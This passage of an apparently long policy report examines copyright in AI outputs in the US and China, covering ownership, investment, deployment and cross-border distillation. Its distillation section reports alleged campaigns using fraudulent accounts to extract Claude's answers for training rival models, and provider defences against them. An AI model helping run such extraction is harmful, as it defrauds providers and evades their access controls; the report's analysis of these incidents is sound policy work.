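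The model has a single government, and Yang and Zhang leave the case of several regulators to later work. This limitation matters most for competition between the United States and China. Suppose every creator in both countries sells half her work in China, which gives full protection, and half in the United States, which gives half protection. Her average protection, φ, is then 0.75 wherever she lives, and 76 of 100 creators in each country use AI. China's rule therefore increases AI use equally in both countries, and developers in both gain.

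The model also leaves out user feedback, which developers can use to improve an AI system without any new human artwork. If stronger protection brought in more users, it would also help developers by giving them more of this feedback.

Some evidence supports the model's prediction that better AI tools draw people away from human creation. H. Tai Lam of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Samuel Goldberg of Stanford studied an online marketplace that began to accept AI-generated images. The total number of images for sale soared and the number of human-made ones fell sharply, according to Stanford's business school. Buyers often preferred the AI images.

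In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found something similar on Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists share illustrations. Illustrators who drew characters from series that AI users also favoured, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than others did. They also avoided the tags that were popular for AI pictures and drew characters from a wider range of series. On DeviantArt, another art site, digital artists cut their monthly posts by 21 percent after the site introduced its own image generator.

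None of these changes came from a rule on ownership, so they show that the supply of human work responds to AI, but not how much it would respond to copyright in AI outputs. Artists who post less may also be producing as much as before but keeping more of it off the open web, where developers could train on it.

Artists' earnings have held up better than their uploads. Gallup describes a study of several American data sets that found little evidence that AI had broadly reduced what artists earn. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) found that artists were changing which tasks they did, often using AI to develop ideas, but were not yet suffering much harm in the labour market. Makridis does not rule out later harm. If earnings hold up, fewer people will have reason to give up human work than the simple example implies.

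### Other economic models

Most other economic work on AI and copyright covers training or infringement, not who should own outputs. The economist Joshua Gans published a model in 2024 that separates small AI models from large ones. Developers of small models can identify the owners of their training data and sign contracts with them, and copyright then encourages creators and benefits society. Developers of models trained on much of the web cannot do this, so Gans suggests letting them train first and letting owners who suffer harm seek compensation afterwards.

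Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose a test for when an AI output infringes an earlier work. Courts ask whether the two are substantially similar. Under the proposed test, the output would infringe if the system could not have produced it without that work in its training data.

A simple version puts every work on a line. Suppose there are four existing works, at 1, 4, 6 and 9, and an AI system can produce anything between the lowest and the highest. Without the work at 1, it could produce only outputs between 4 and 9, and without the work at 9, only outputs between 1 and 6. Removing just the work at 4 or just the work at 6 changes nothing. An output between 4 and 6 therefore depends on no single work and is free to use, while an output at 2 depends on the work at 1 and infringes it.

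This free zone grows as more works accumulate. Liang and Lu prove that it eventually covers nearly everything the system can make if very unusual works are rare enough. If such works keep appearing fairly often, some outputs may always depend on one person's work.

Their rule would affect the value of owning an output. A designer could have copyright in her AI picture and still be unable to sell it if the system could not have made the picture without one photographer's work. The rule might be expensive to apply, because a court would need to know what a model would have produced if it had been trained without a particular work.

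### Investment and the dates of the rulings

The two countries' courts took different directions within about fourteen weeks. The American trial court ruled against Thaler on 18 August 2023. The Beijing Internet Court ruled for Li on 27 November, according to *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China* (Lin 2025). Investment in the two countries can be compared after these rulings, but the comparison is not a true experiment. The investment figures in the table come from Stanford University's AI Index, which counts private investment in AI companies.

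| Year | United States | China | Main copyright decisions on AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $67.2 billion | $7.8 billion | A US court rules against Thaler; a Beijing court rules for Li |
| 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | None that changed the general position in either country |
| 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | The US Copyright Office says prompts alone are not enough and an appeals court rules against Thaler; a Changshu court protects Lin Chen's picture |

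The investment figures in the table do not show whether refusing or granting ownership of AI outputs attracts money. American investment was about nine times as large as Chinese investment in 2023 and 23 times as large in 2025. Chinese investment fell by 44 percent in 2023 but has risen every year since the ruling in Li v. Liu, which supported protection.

Investors were mostly paying for models and computing power. In 2025 OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round, more than three times the private investment the index counted in China that year. Market researchers valued the global stock-image business, which depends on owning pictures, at $6.4 billion in 2022, about 2 percent of private American AI investment in 2025. Even if ownership of AI outputs doubled that business, the change would be hard to see in national totals.

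American controls on chip exports, a slump in Chinese venture capital and the success of ChatGPT also affected investment in the same years, and any of them could have had a larger effect than a ruling about pictures. The index leaves out much of the money that Chinese government funds put into AI, so it probably understates the Chinese total.

Even the dates of changes in American law are less clear than they look. The Copyright Office's report of 29 January 2025 disappointed people who wanted to own what they made by prompting AI. The next day the Office registered Kent Keirsey's picture of American cheese, a registration that Quinn Emanuel's *Copyrightability of AI-Generated Content in China and the US* (2025) describes as a first for an image made with AI. An investor that week could have taken either event as a sign of where the law was going.

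Figures for the creative industries do not show how much of the output came from AI. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis valued arts and cultural production at about $1.17 trillion in 2023, or 4.2 percent of the economy. China's National Bureau of Statistics put culture and related industries at nearly 6 trillion yuan that year (about $840 billion), or 4.6 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable because the Chinese one includes some manufacturing of cultural equipment. Creative industries in both countries also depend far more on household spending, advertising and rules about films and games than on who owns AI-generated pictures.

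With only two countries, researchers also cannot average out these influences. Each country has one history, which contains dozens of events that might explain the result.

### A study that could show cause

A convincing study would use a change in ownership law that affected some AI outputs but not similar ones. Jason Allen's lawsuit could provide such a change, because a win for him would help prompt-only pictures much more than pictures that people rework by hand. Both kinds come from the same image generators, so a better model should affect their prices in much the same way.

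The researchers would collect listings from several freelancing platforms for at least two years before the decision and check that prices for the two kinds of picture had followed similar trends. They would then test whether prompt-only pictures became more expensive afterwards, and whether the change was larger among clients who planned to use them in the United States. They would also count jobs and total earnings, because the price per picture could rise while clients bought far fewer pictures. Investors and clients might act before a widely expected decision, so the study would also need to examine the months before it.

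If Britain drops protection for computer-generated works, as it has proposed, researchers could run a second test, with sound recordings and films as the comparison group. But so few people use the British rule that a study might find no effect even if ownership matters a good deal in larger markets.

A platform could test how ownership affects the prices of AI pictures without waiting for a court to rule. It could randomly split its AI picture sellers into two equal groups and pay an artist to rework the pictures of both, but pay for copyright registration for only one. The other group's pictures would be sold with no registration or written claim to copyright. The difference in what clients paid would show roughly what they think ownership is worth, separately from the value of a better picture.

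Measuring the effect on investment would need a different comparison, between two kinds of AI company. Some, such as music and image generators, have customers who sell what they make with AI. Others have customers who use AI inside their own businesses, for instance to answer support requests. Both kinds depend on the same investors and need the same chips, but a new right in outputs should help mainly the companies whose customers sell their outputs. If funding for those companies rose faster than for the others after a change in the law, ownership would be a plausible cause. There may be too few of them to detect anything but a large effect.

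The researchers would also have to record where each company works and where its customers sell. If China adopted clear nationwide protection for AI outputs and this attracted companies, they should open offices and hire staff there. If the benefit instead depends on where customers sell, as national treatment implies, an Ohio company whose customers sell heavily in China should gain about as much as a similar company in Hangzhou, without moving any staff.

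## How ownership rules affect the speed of deployment

A copyright rule is unlikely to show up in national investment figures, but its effect on whether companies use AI is easier to trace through their contracts, staff rules and warnings to investors. These documents suggest that lack of ownership rarely stops a large company from using AI, but affects which jobs the company gives to AI and how much work people do on the output afterwards. Fear of infringing someone else's rights seems to have caused more outright refusals to use AI.

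### What AI providers promise their customers

AI providers in both countries generally give up any claim to what their customers make. In its terms for schools, Anthropic agrees that the customer "owns its Outputs" and assigns the customer Anthropic's rights in them, "if any". Where the law recognises no copyright in the output, this means only that Anthropic won't object to how the customer uses it. OpenAI has similar terms and warns that other customers may receive similar outputs.

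DeepSeek's terms of early 2025 also assigned to users any rights the company had in outputs. They allowed users to train other models on those outputs, which American providers generally forbid. American and Chinese terms on ownership are therefore much the same, but the assignment can be worth more in China, where some courts recognise copyright in outputs. In Li v. Liu, the Beijing court noted that the developer of the image model claimed no rights in the pictures. According to the law firm Haiwen & Partners in the Chambers guide, people who contribute to the same output usually settle their shares by contract.

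American providers also promise to defend business customers against infringement claims. Microsoft made this promise for its Copilot products in September 2023, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic followed by the end of the year. The provider pays for the customer's defence and any damages if the customer kept the safety filters on and did not try to copy anyone's work. Users of free versions generally get no such protection.

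Chinese providers seem to advertise this kind of promise much less. Haiwen & Partners warns that a provider's terms generally cannot block a claim by an outside rights-holder, so a Chinese company that publishes an infringing output has to answer the claim first and take up any dispute with its provider afterwards.

No major provider seems to compensate customers whose output turns out to be free for anyone to copy. This does not prove that customers are indifferent to ownership, because an American provider that promised this would have to pay out on nearly every unedited picture. But the promises providers do make show which worry they thought was costing them sales.

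### Film, games and books

Film studios need to own their work because they sell exclusive rights to broadcasters, distributors and toy makers. Netflix's *Using Generative AI in Content Production* (2025) lets the companies that make its shows use AI without written approval under certain conditions. The outputs must be temporary, stay out of the finished show, and not reproduce identifiable parts of other people's work. The tools must not keep or train on production material, and should be secure business versions where possible. AI must not replace actors' performances or union work without consent. Netflix wants written approval before anyone generates main characters or settings central to the story, which are the parts that sequels and merchandise depend on.

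Netflix said in July 2025 that it had used generative AI to make a finished scene of a building collapsing in the Argentine series *El Eternauta*, and that the sequence took a tenth of the usual time. Under the American rules, a company in this position would have no copyright in the generated shot but would keep it in the rest of the series, and a rival would gain little from copying a shot that lasts a few seconds.

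How long ownership rules delay a studio depends on how much of the work it needs to own. Suppose an animated series needs 400 backgrounds and 20 drawings of its main characters, and an artist takes two hours to rework each AI picture creatively. Reworking everything would take one artist 21 weeks, but reworking only the characters would take one week. Most studios would probably rework the characters and accept that others could copy the backgrounds.

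Since its annual report for 2023, Netflix has warned investors that competitors may use AI better than it does, that AI may expose it to more infringement claims, and that legal protection for AI-generated material is uncertain. A company facing all of these risks has good reason to use AI quickly wherever it does not need to own the result.

The games industry offers a rough before-and-after comparison. In mid-2023 Valve, which runs Steam, the largest shop for PC games, rejected some games with AI-generated art unless the developers could show they had rights to the AI's training data. In January 2024 it began accepting most of these games if developers disclosed any AI use and promised the content was lawful. About one in five of the games released on Steam in 2025 up to July disclosed using generative AI, according to a count by the industry newsletter Totally Human Media.

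American ownership rules did not loosen in that period, so a store's worry about infringement, not the ownership rules, had held these games back. Once that worry eased, thousands of developers went ahead without secure ownership. The comparison is imperfect because image generators were also improving, and some developers had probably been using AI without telling anyone.

Book publishing depends even more on exclusive rights, since a publisher makes much of its money by licensing translations, audiobooks and films. Authors usually have to guarantee in their contracts that they own what they submit, and an author who submits unedited AI text may be unable to do so. Self-published authors face fewer obstacles. Amazon lets them sell AI-generated books if they tell the company, and it counts machine-written text as AI-generated even if the author edited it heavily. In 2023 it also limited how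 many new titles an author could publish in a day, which suggests that people were uploading machine-written books without waiting for copyright protection.

### AI-made dramas in China

Chinese companies have deployed AI fastest in short dramas, which are series of very brief episodes watched on phones. Short dramas of all kinds earned about 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in 2024, more than China's cinema box office. A newer type, the comic drama, tells a story with animated pictures, which are now often generated by AI. Industry estimates put the comic drama market at roughly 17 billion yuan in 2025.

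This growth took place while Chinese courts disagreed over whether anyone could own such pictures, and several were asking claimants for more proof. Li v. Liu is a weak explanation for the growth, because a producer could not have relied on one Beijing ruling across thousands of pictures. Producers earn money from advertising, viewers' payments and the platforms, and they can replace a copied series within weeks.

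Many producers also have protection that does not depend on the images. If a person wrote the novel or script, the owner of the copyright in the story can stop others from adapting it, however the images were made. In a dispute in Tianjin, someone used an AI tool to turn another person's text into a comic drama and posted it online. The judge compared the text and the drama sentence by sentence, found them substantially similar, and applied the rule on AI users that the Supreme People's Court had issued in September 2026. The parties then settled, according to Beijing Daily, and the producer deleted the drama and paid compensation.

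A producer can therefore own a valuable series by buying the rights to a good story. Companies that generate both the story and the pictures own little, so they have to keep releasing new series faster than others can copy the old ones.

### Who owns the code that AI writes

Software companies have accepted the largest gap in ownership. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its own systems, up from a low single-digit share in early 2025, according to Whalesbook's *Anthropic Flags Recursive AI Risks Amid IPO Filing*. Rentier Digital traces the figure to *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic's engineers reportedly produce eight times as much each quarter as they did between 2021 and 2024.

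"Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* (2026) calls the practice pervasive and argues that companies are giving up copyright for speed, whether they know it or not. *Tech's AI Coding Boom On Collision Course With Copyright* (Moreno, 2026) adds that a company that relies on AI for more of its code may find it harder to claim exclusive rights when someone copies or leaks that code.

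A company can regain some copyright protection by having engineers rewrite and arrange AI-generated code. The law firm Fenwick notes in *When Code Writes Itself* that this makes copyright an added expense, whereas it used to arise automatically as programmers worked. Suppose an AI system writes 100,000 lines of code in a day and an engineer can creatively rework 500 lines a day. Reworking all of it would take her 200 working days, while reworking the 2,000 most important lines would take four. Few companies would rework everything, because the delay would cost more than the copyright is worth.

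Anthropic faced this problem at the end of March 2026, when it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a routine update. It sent copyright notices to have copies removed from the code-sharing site GitHub, and other programmers used AI to rewrite the tool in other languages. Nobody has tested in court how much of the leaked code copyright covered. Even full copyright might not have stopped the rewritten versions.

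The table shows how far each form of protection helps when an AI system wrote most of a program.

| Protection | If someone copies leaked code | If a rival rebuilds the product without seeing the code |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in human edits and arrangement | Covers only the parts people wrote or arranged | No help |
| Secrecy | Works against whoever took it, but not against strangers once the code is public | No help |
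| Contract | Binds only people who agreed to it | Helps if the rival is a customer who promised not to imitate the product |
| Patent | Works if the code uses the invention | Works for the patented method, if a person conceived it |
| Speed | The company can release a better version | The company stays ahead only as long as it keeps improving |

Secrecy works best for companies that run their software on their own servers. China's Supreme People's Court confirmed this in a case about fingertip recognition, as Haiwen & Partners explains. Anyone could use the product, but its training code remained a trade secret because the company had encrypted it and restricted access. Chinese courts can also treat unauthorised use of a company's programming interface or data as unfair competition, which gives a Chinese software company a claim even where copyright fails.

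On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs to sell shares to the American public. The form must describe serious risks to investors. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reproduces the passage on copyright. In it, Anthropic warns that courts have not settled how copyright and open-source licences apply to training, and defends its own training as fair use. The passage does not address who owns the code Claude writes.

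The filing's other legal risks include liability for what AI agents do and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). Anthropic has less reason than most software companies to worry about its code, because customers pay to use its model and it keeps the model's trained parameters secret.

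### Rebuilt games and cloned office software

AI is also weakening software copyright by making programs easier to imitate. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (404 Media, 2026) reports that hobbyists have begun using AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years for each game. On 15 October the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that the job suits AI agents because a computer can automatically check whether the rebuilt code produces the original game.

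People have also used AI to write clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products, with most functions working. 404 Media places these clones in a legal grey area. Copyright generally does not cover what a program does, so watching how a spreadsheet program behaves and having AI write a new one may not be infringement. Reconstructing a game from its program files is closer to copying the original, and the game's music and art remain under copyright.

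People wrote most of Office and Photoshop, so Microsoft and Adobe have about as much copyright protection as software can have, but it did not prevent the clones. If an AI system had written these products, the companies could not stop literal copying either, though a rival who can get a working substitute by describing the product to an AI system has less need to copy the code. Ownership of AI-written code may therefore matter less as AI improves, even though more code falls outside copyright.

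William Blair's *Cracking the Code*, a report for investors, predicts that AI will increase the total amount of software and advises established companies to rely on distribution and on the products that work with theirs. Bloomberg Law's *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software’s Thin Copyright Shield* (2026) asks whether lawmakers should instead create a new kind of intellectual property right. A right strong enough to stop clones would probably slow deployment, because a company building a spreadsheet, for example, would first have to find out who held the rights to spreadsheets.

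Cloning gives users cheaper software sooner, which speeds up deployment. It could also push developers to keep their programs on their own servers, where imitators learn less, and to publish less code for others to build on. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Who answers for an infringing output

Infringing another firm's rights can cost a company much more than not owning its AI-generated images. Suppose a company prints 100,000 boxes with an AI-generated picture, at 50 cents each. If it doesn't own the picture and a competitor copies it, the company can still use its boxes. If the picture turns out to reproduce another firm's cartoon character, a court can order the company to stop using the boxes. The company then loses $50,000 of packaging and may owe damages as well. An American court can find the company liable even if it did not know about the character.

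Chinese law treats the user's knowledge in a broadly similar way, at least as Haiwen & Partners described it five days before the Supreme People's Court issued its Opinions. In the firm's view, a user who generates something substantially similar to a protected work can infringe without knowing it, and her knowledge mainly affects the damages. Courts can award up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) when the loss cannot be calculated, and can multiply damages by up to five for deliberate and serious infringement. The Opinions' test is whether the user knew or should have known of the earlier work, so it is somewhat unclear what she owes if she had no way of knowing.

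Developers and providers get gentler treatment under the Opinions. According to the Beijing Youth Daily, a judge decides how much care each party owed based on the technology and business model, each party's role in making the output, who supplied the training data, what precautions each took and who profited. Zhao explains that the court made fault the general test for harm caused by AI, so the injured person normally has to prove that someone was careless. The court reasoned that heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young.

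The court thus used liability to help the AI industry in the same document where it declined to decide on copyright in outputs. The Chinese scholars' draft AI law would go further by relieving people of liability if they give away open-source components and clearly explain the components' functions and risks.

Chinese courts had already been lenient with providers. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the chatbot offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise and that the chatbot's words did not bind the company, Zhejiang's legal newspaper reported in January 2026.

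Users get less lenient treatment. In March 2026 a Beijing court ordered a user to apologise and pay compensation for AI-generated videos that made false claims about a dead livestreaming host. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (July 2026) quotes the presiding judge's advice to check AI material before publishing it. The host's agency sued over its reputation, so the ruling did not address copyright, but it makes whoever publishes the material responsible for checking it. A marketing department that generates hundreds of videos a day may take longer to check them than to make them.

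AI-written code also carries infringement risks. The software company Black Duck audited 947 commercial codebases and found licence conflicts in 68 percent, after the largest one-year rise it has recorded, according to KJK's *The Hidden Legal Risks of AI Transformation* (2026). Black Duck partly blames AI assistants that reproduce open-source code without its licence. Some of these licences require anyone who distributes a modified program to share its source code, so a company could have to release code it meant to keep secret. Black Duck sells tools for finding such conflicts, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The conflicts evidently did not stop these companies from using the code.

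Liability therefore seems to slow large companies more than lack of ownership does. Valve rejected games over rights in training data, and AI providers had to offer protection against lawsuits to reassure business customers. But companies can reduce their legal risk with filters, checks and a provider's promise to cover claims, so liability mostly delays deployment. Lack of ownership may matter more to a small business that sells pictures, since few people would bother to sue it and others can copy its only product.

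### Microsoft and GitHub's warning against the adoption figures

In 2023, Microsoft and GitHub warned the U.S. Copyright Office that weak protection would slow adoption. American law has since mostly confirmed that prompts alone are not enough for copyright, so adoption should have suffered if the companies were right about the market as a whole.

There is little sign that ownership rules are slowing the deployment of AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent in three months. It calls the quarter disappointing, but attributes this mainly to stronger competing models and customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's own, not to copyright. JPMorgan's *Q3 2026 Software Market Trends Report* (2026) finds that companies already use AI across many parts of their business and that most expect to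 spend more on it over the next year.

Use has also grown quickly in China, where the law is less settled. It had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, according to official figures cited by China Daily, up from about 249 million a year earlier. Most of them probably asked questions or wrote messages, for which ownership hardly matters.

Companies that hesitate to deploy AI mostly cite concerns other than who owns the output. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes growing alarm at the cost of AI. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40 percent reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. Anthropic's customers also have to worry about losing access to the models. AI Founders' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Is the Vendor-Risk Memo Claude Never Sent You* (2026) lists an outage in March and a June export-control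 order that cut off every customer's access to two models.

None of this shows how fast adoption would have been with full ownership. Microsoft and GitHub could be right that stronger rights would have added some users, since an increase of a few percent would not be noticeable when adoption is growing this fast. Their warning is most plausible for people who sell AI output and cannot easily rework it, such as a freelancer who uses AI because she cannot draw. She will probably still use AI, because her competitors do, but charge less for her pictures because anyone can copy them.

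The relative delay could also grow as AI gets faster. When a usable picture took an hour of prompting, two hours of handwork to secure ownership tripled the total time. If prompting takes one minute, the same handwork makes up nearly all of the total. Companies that insist on owning everything would then fall further behind those that don't, which would give them a reason to stop insisting or to ask lawmakers for a right that requires less human work.

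## How AI outputs cross borders as training data

Companies can also train other models on AI outputs. A developer in Hangzhou can receive an American model's answer within seconds, while exporting advanced American chips to China requires a licence that the US government may refuse. American developers say Chinese rivals have trained on large numbers of their models' answers, and the US government agrees. Copyright does little to stop this in either country, so providers have turned to other laws and to their own technical defences.

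### Why a rival wants the answers

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a second, usually stronger model, the "teacher". A developer asks the teacher many questions, discards the poor answers and trains the student to give answers like the good ones.

Web pages rarely show someone working through a hard problem step by step. A strong model can write such a solution for any problem the developer chooses, including the kinds that the model being trained keeps getting wrong. If a worked solution costs $100 from an expert and 10 cents from a model, ten thousand solutions would cost $1 million from experts and $1,000 from the model.

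A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria. Developers can use such grades in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that draws on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with a smaller OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer said the method was attractive because a team could keep the answer to one expensive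 query and use it repeatedly.

Distillation can pass on selected skills, but it cannot reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. American laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the two governments disagree about training on a competitor's answers without permission.

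### What the American laboratories allege

OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In February 2026 it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Lawfare notes that Google reported one campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That June, it accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities in a letter to two senators, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026).

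| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Skills the questions targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

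Anthropic says the Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026, which works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which would be unusual for an ordinary customer.

These are Anthropic's own counts, and *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, points out that nobody outside the company has checked them. The counts also don't show how many answers went into training. Jernite and colleagues think DeepSeek's access was too small to explain how good its models are, and DeepSeek accounted for under 1 percent of the February total. But its 150,000 exchanges are 14 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project, so well-chosen answers could have helped in the last stages of training.

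In September 2026, three US security agencies named the same four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reports that the agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

The evidence for that stronger claim is thin. SCSP charts the leading models of both countries on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The American lead shrank to about 3 points in January 2025 and then grew to about 9 by November, although the agencies say extraction continued throughout. The gap might have grown more without extraction, and SCSP cautions that test scores cannot distinguish gains from China's own engineering from gains due to distillation.

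### What China replied and what Washington has done

China's Commerce Ministry called the September accusations groundless and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July the ministry had accused American companies of distilling Chinese models, though it does not seem to have published counts like Anthropic's.

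At talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. The American side had said only that some of the activity could amount to theft. No court seems to have ruled on whether it does.

The main bill in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It would create a public list of companies that extract capabilities from American models and let the government sanction them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, and the White House issued a memorandum on the subject the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, supports action but wants Congress to narrow the bill so it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

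A second bill, introduced in October, would have the government's standards institute write voluntary guidance on distillation attacks. The institute would first have to define these attacks and distinguish them from normal sharing among developers of open models. One sponsor, Representative Pat Harrigan, argues that China can stay six to twelve months behind and "distill and steal" for 5 to 10 percent of the cost, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). His argument resembles the investment case for owning AI outputs.

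The US government has otherwise held back. The Commerce Department put off adding DeepSeek to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the department had listed none of the Chinese developers over distillation. Anthropic reported that month that its new defences had cut the amount of reasoning an outsider could extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent. It admitted that the defences cost some revenue and could inconvenience honest users.

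### One case under six kinds of law

Suppose a company in Hangzhou opens accounts with an American provider under false names and buys a million answers to programming questions. It trains a model on them in China and publishes the model for anyone to download.

An American court would probably reject the provider's copyright claim at once, because no person wrote the answers. The only human contribution was the questions, which the Hangzhou company wrote. The provider's terms also give customers whatever rights exist in the outputs. A provider could transfer those rights only to customers who follow the terms, but it would then be suing over rights that probably do not exist.

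Even if the provider held copyright in every answer, it might not be able to stop another developer from training a student model on them. The student learns how to solve programming problems, and copyright does not cover methods. The provider would have to argue that training on the answers is itself unlawful, which American developers deny when authors sue them. Under the test that a Shanghai court applied in April 2026, infringement would also require the student to produce something substantially similar to the answers.

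The Hangzhou company broke its contract by using the provider's outputs to train a rival model, and signing under a false name hardly excuses the breach. But to recover damages, the provider has to find out who was behind the accounts, prove its losses and collect from a company with few American assets. Chinese courts have enforced only a small number of American judgments. The contract also doesn't bind people who download the student model, because they never agreed to it.

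The provider might also face an obstacle at home. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against a company that had collected its users' public posts. He reasoned that X was trying to use its terms of service to create a private copyright system. An AI provider that uses its terms to control answers that no one owns could meet the same objection, although its customers have plainly agreed to those terms.

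**Trade secrets.** The Hangzhou company obtained answers that the provider sells to the public, not the model's trained parameters, which are the provider's secret. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls it a novel question whether answers extracted in bulk can be trade secrets.

A 2020 ruling by the federal appeals court in Atlanta gives the provider some support. A company had used software to collect millions of life-insurance quotes from a rival's public website. The court held that this could be improper even though any visitor could look up a single quote. The provider could argue by analogy that a million answers reveal something about its model that one answer does not. Federal law also counts misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, which would cover the false names. But the same law permits reverse engineering,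 and the Hangzhou company would say it had only studied how a product behaves.

**Computer-access law.** The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to use a computer without authorisation. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that someone allowed to see information does not break this law by using that information for a forbidden purpose. The Act therefore probably does not cover training on answers obtained through an honest account. According to Just Security, the false credentials make the Act a more direct fit than trade-secret law. Prosecutors would still struggle to bring anyone to trial, because China does not extradite its citizens.

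**Export controls and sanctions.** Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing export controls do not cover large-scale distillation. The government can restrict a model itself, but when it restricted two of Anthropic's in June 2026, Anthropic switched them off for customers everywhere.

The Entity List is more precise and can be used whether or not anyone owns the answers. Officials need only reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a company's activities threaten national security or foreign policy. Listing the Hangzhou company would cut it off from American chips and software, which might hurt it more than damages would, but would not compensate the provider or withdraw the published model.

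The president could go further and freeze the company's assets under emergency powers, as Just Security recommends if milder steps fail. An order aimed at the answers themselves could be blocked, because Congress exempted "informational materials" from those powers. Judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

China's revised unfair competition law, which took effect in October 2025, forbids a business to use fraud or get around technical controls to obtain data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. On paper, this law may best fit an AI provider's claim, because the provider doesn't have to show that its outputs have a human author or are secret.

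The provider would have to persuade a Chinese court that answers it generated for a paying customer are its own data. It would also have to show harm to competition, which is difficult for a company like Anthropic that does not sell its models in China. In 2025 a Beijing court treated the copying of a video filter's AI model as unfair competition, but the rival's model had nearly the same structure and parameters, and a student model trained on another model's answers need not share either. Jernite and colleagues say the wider purpose of China's competition rules is to keep digital markets open to challengers, and a judge with that aim might sympathise with the student's developer.

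The provider's position depends heavily on how the company got the answers.

| Law | Accounts under false names | Honest account, broken terms | Answers that users had posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Almost no claim | Almost no claim | Almost no claim for the provider |
| Contract | Good claim, hard to collect | Good claim, hard to collect abroad | None |
| Trade secrets | Arguable | Weak | None |
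| Computer access | Arguable | Weak | None |
| Entity List | Available | Available if officials see a security risk | Available in theory, hard to justify |
| Chinese unfair competition | Arguable | Weaker | Weak |

### Personal data in conversations

Both countries limit the transfer of personal data abroad, but AI answers about programming contain very little of it. The limits matter more for records of what users ask, which can include details about their health, debts and family troubles.

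A Chinese company that wants to send such records abroad generally has to pass a security review, obtain a certification or sign a contract on how the recipient will use and protect them. Smaller transfers are exempt, including ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people a year. In the United States, a Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 bars companies from selling large sets of sensitive personal data to Chinese buyers. The rule covers health data on more than 10,000 Americans, even if the names have been removed.

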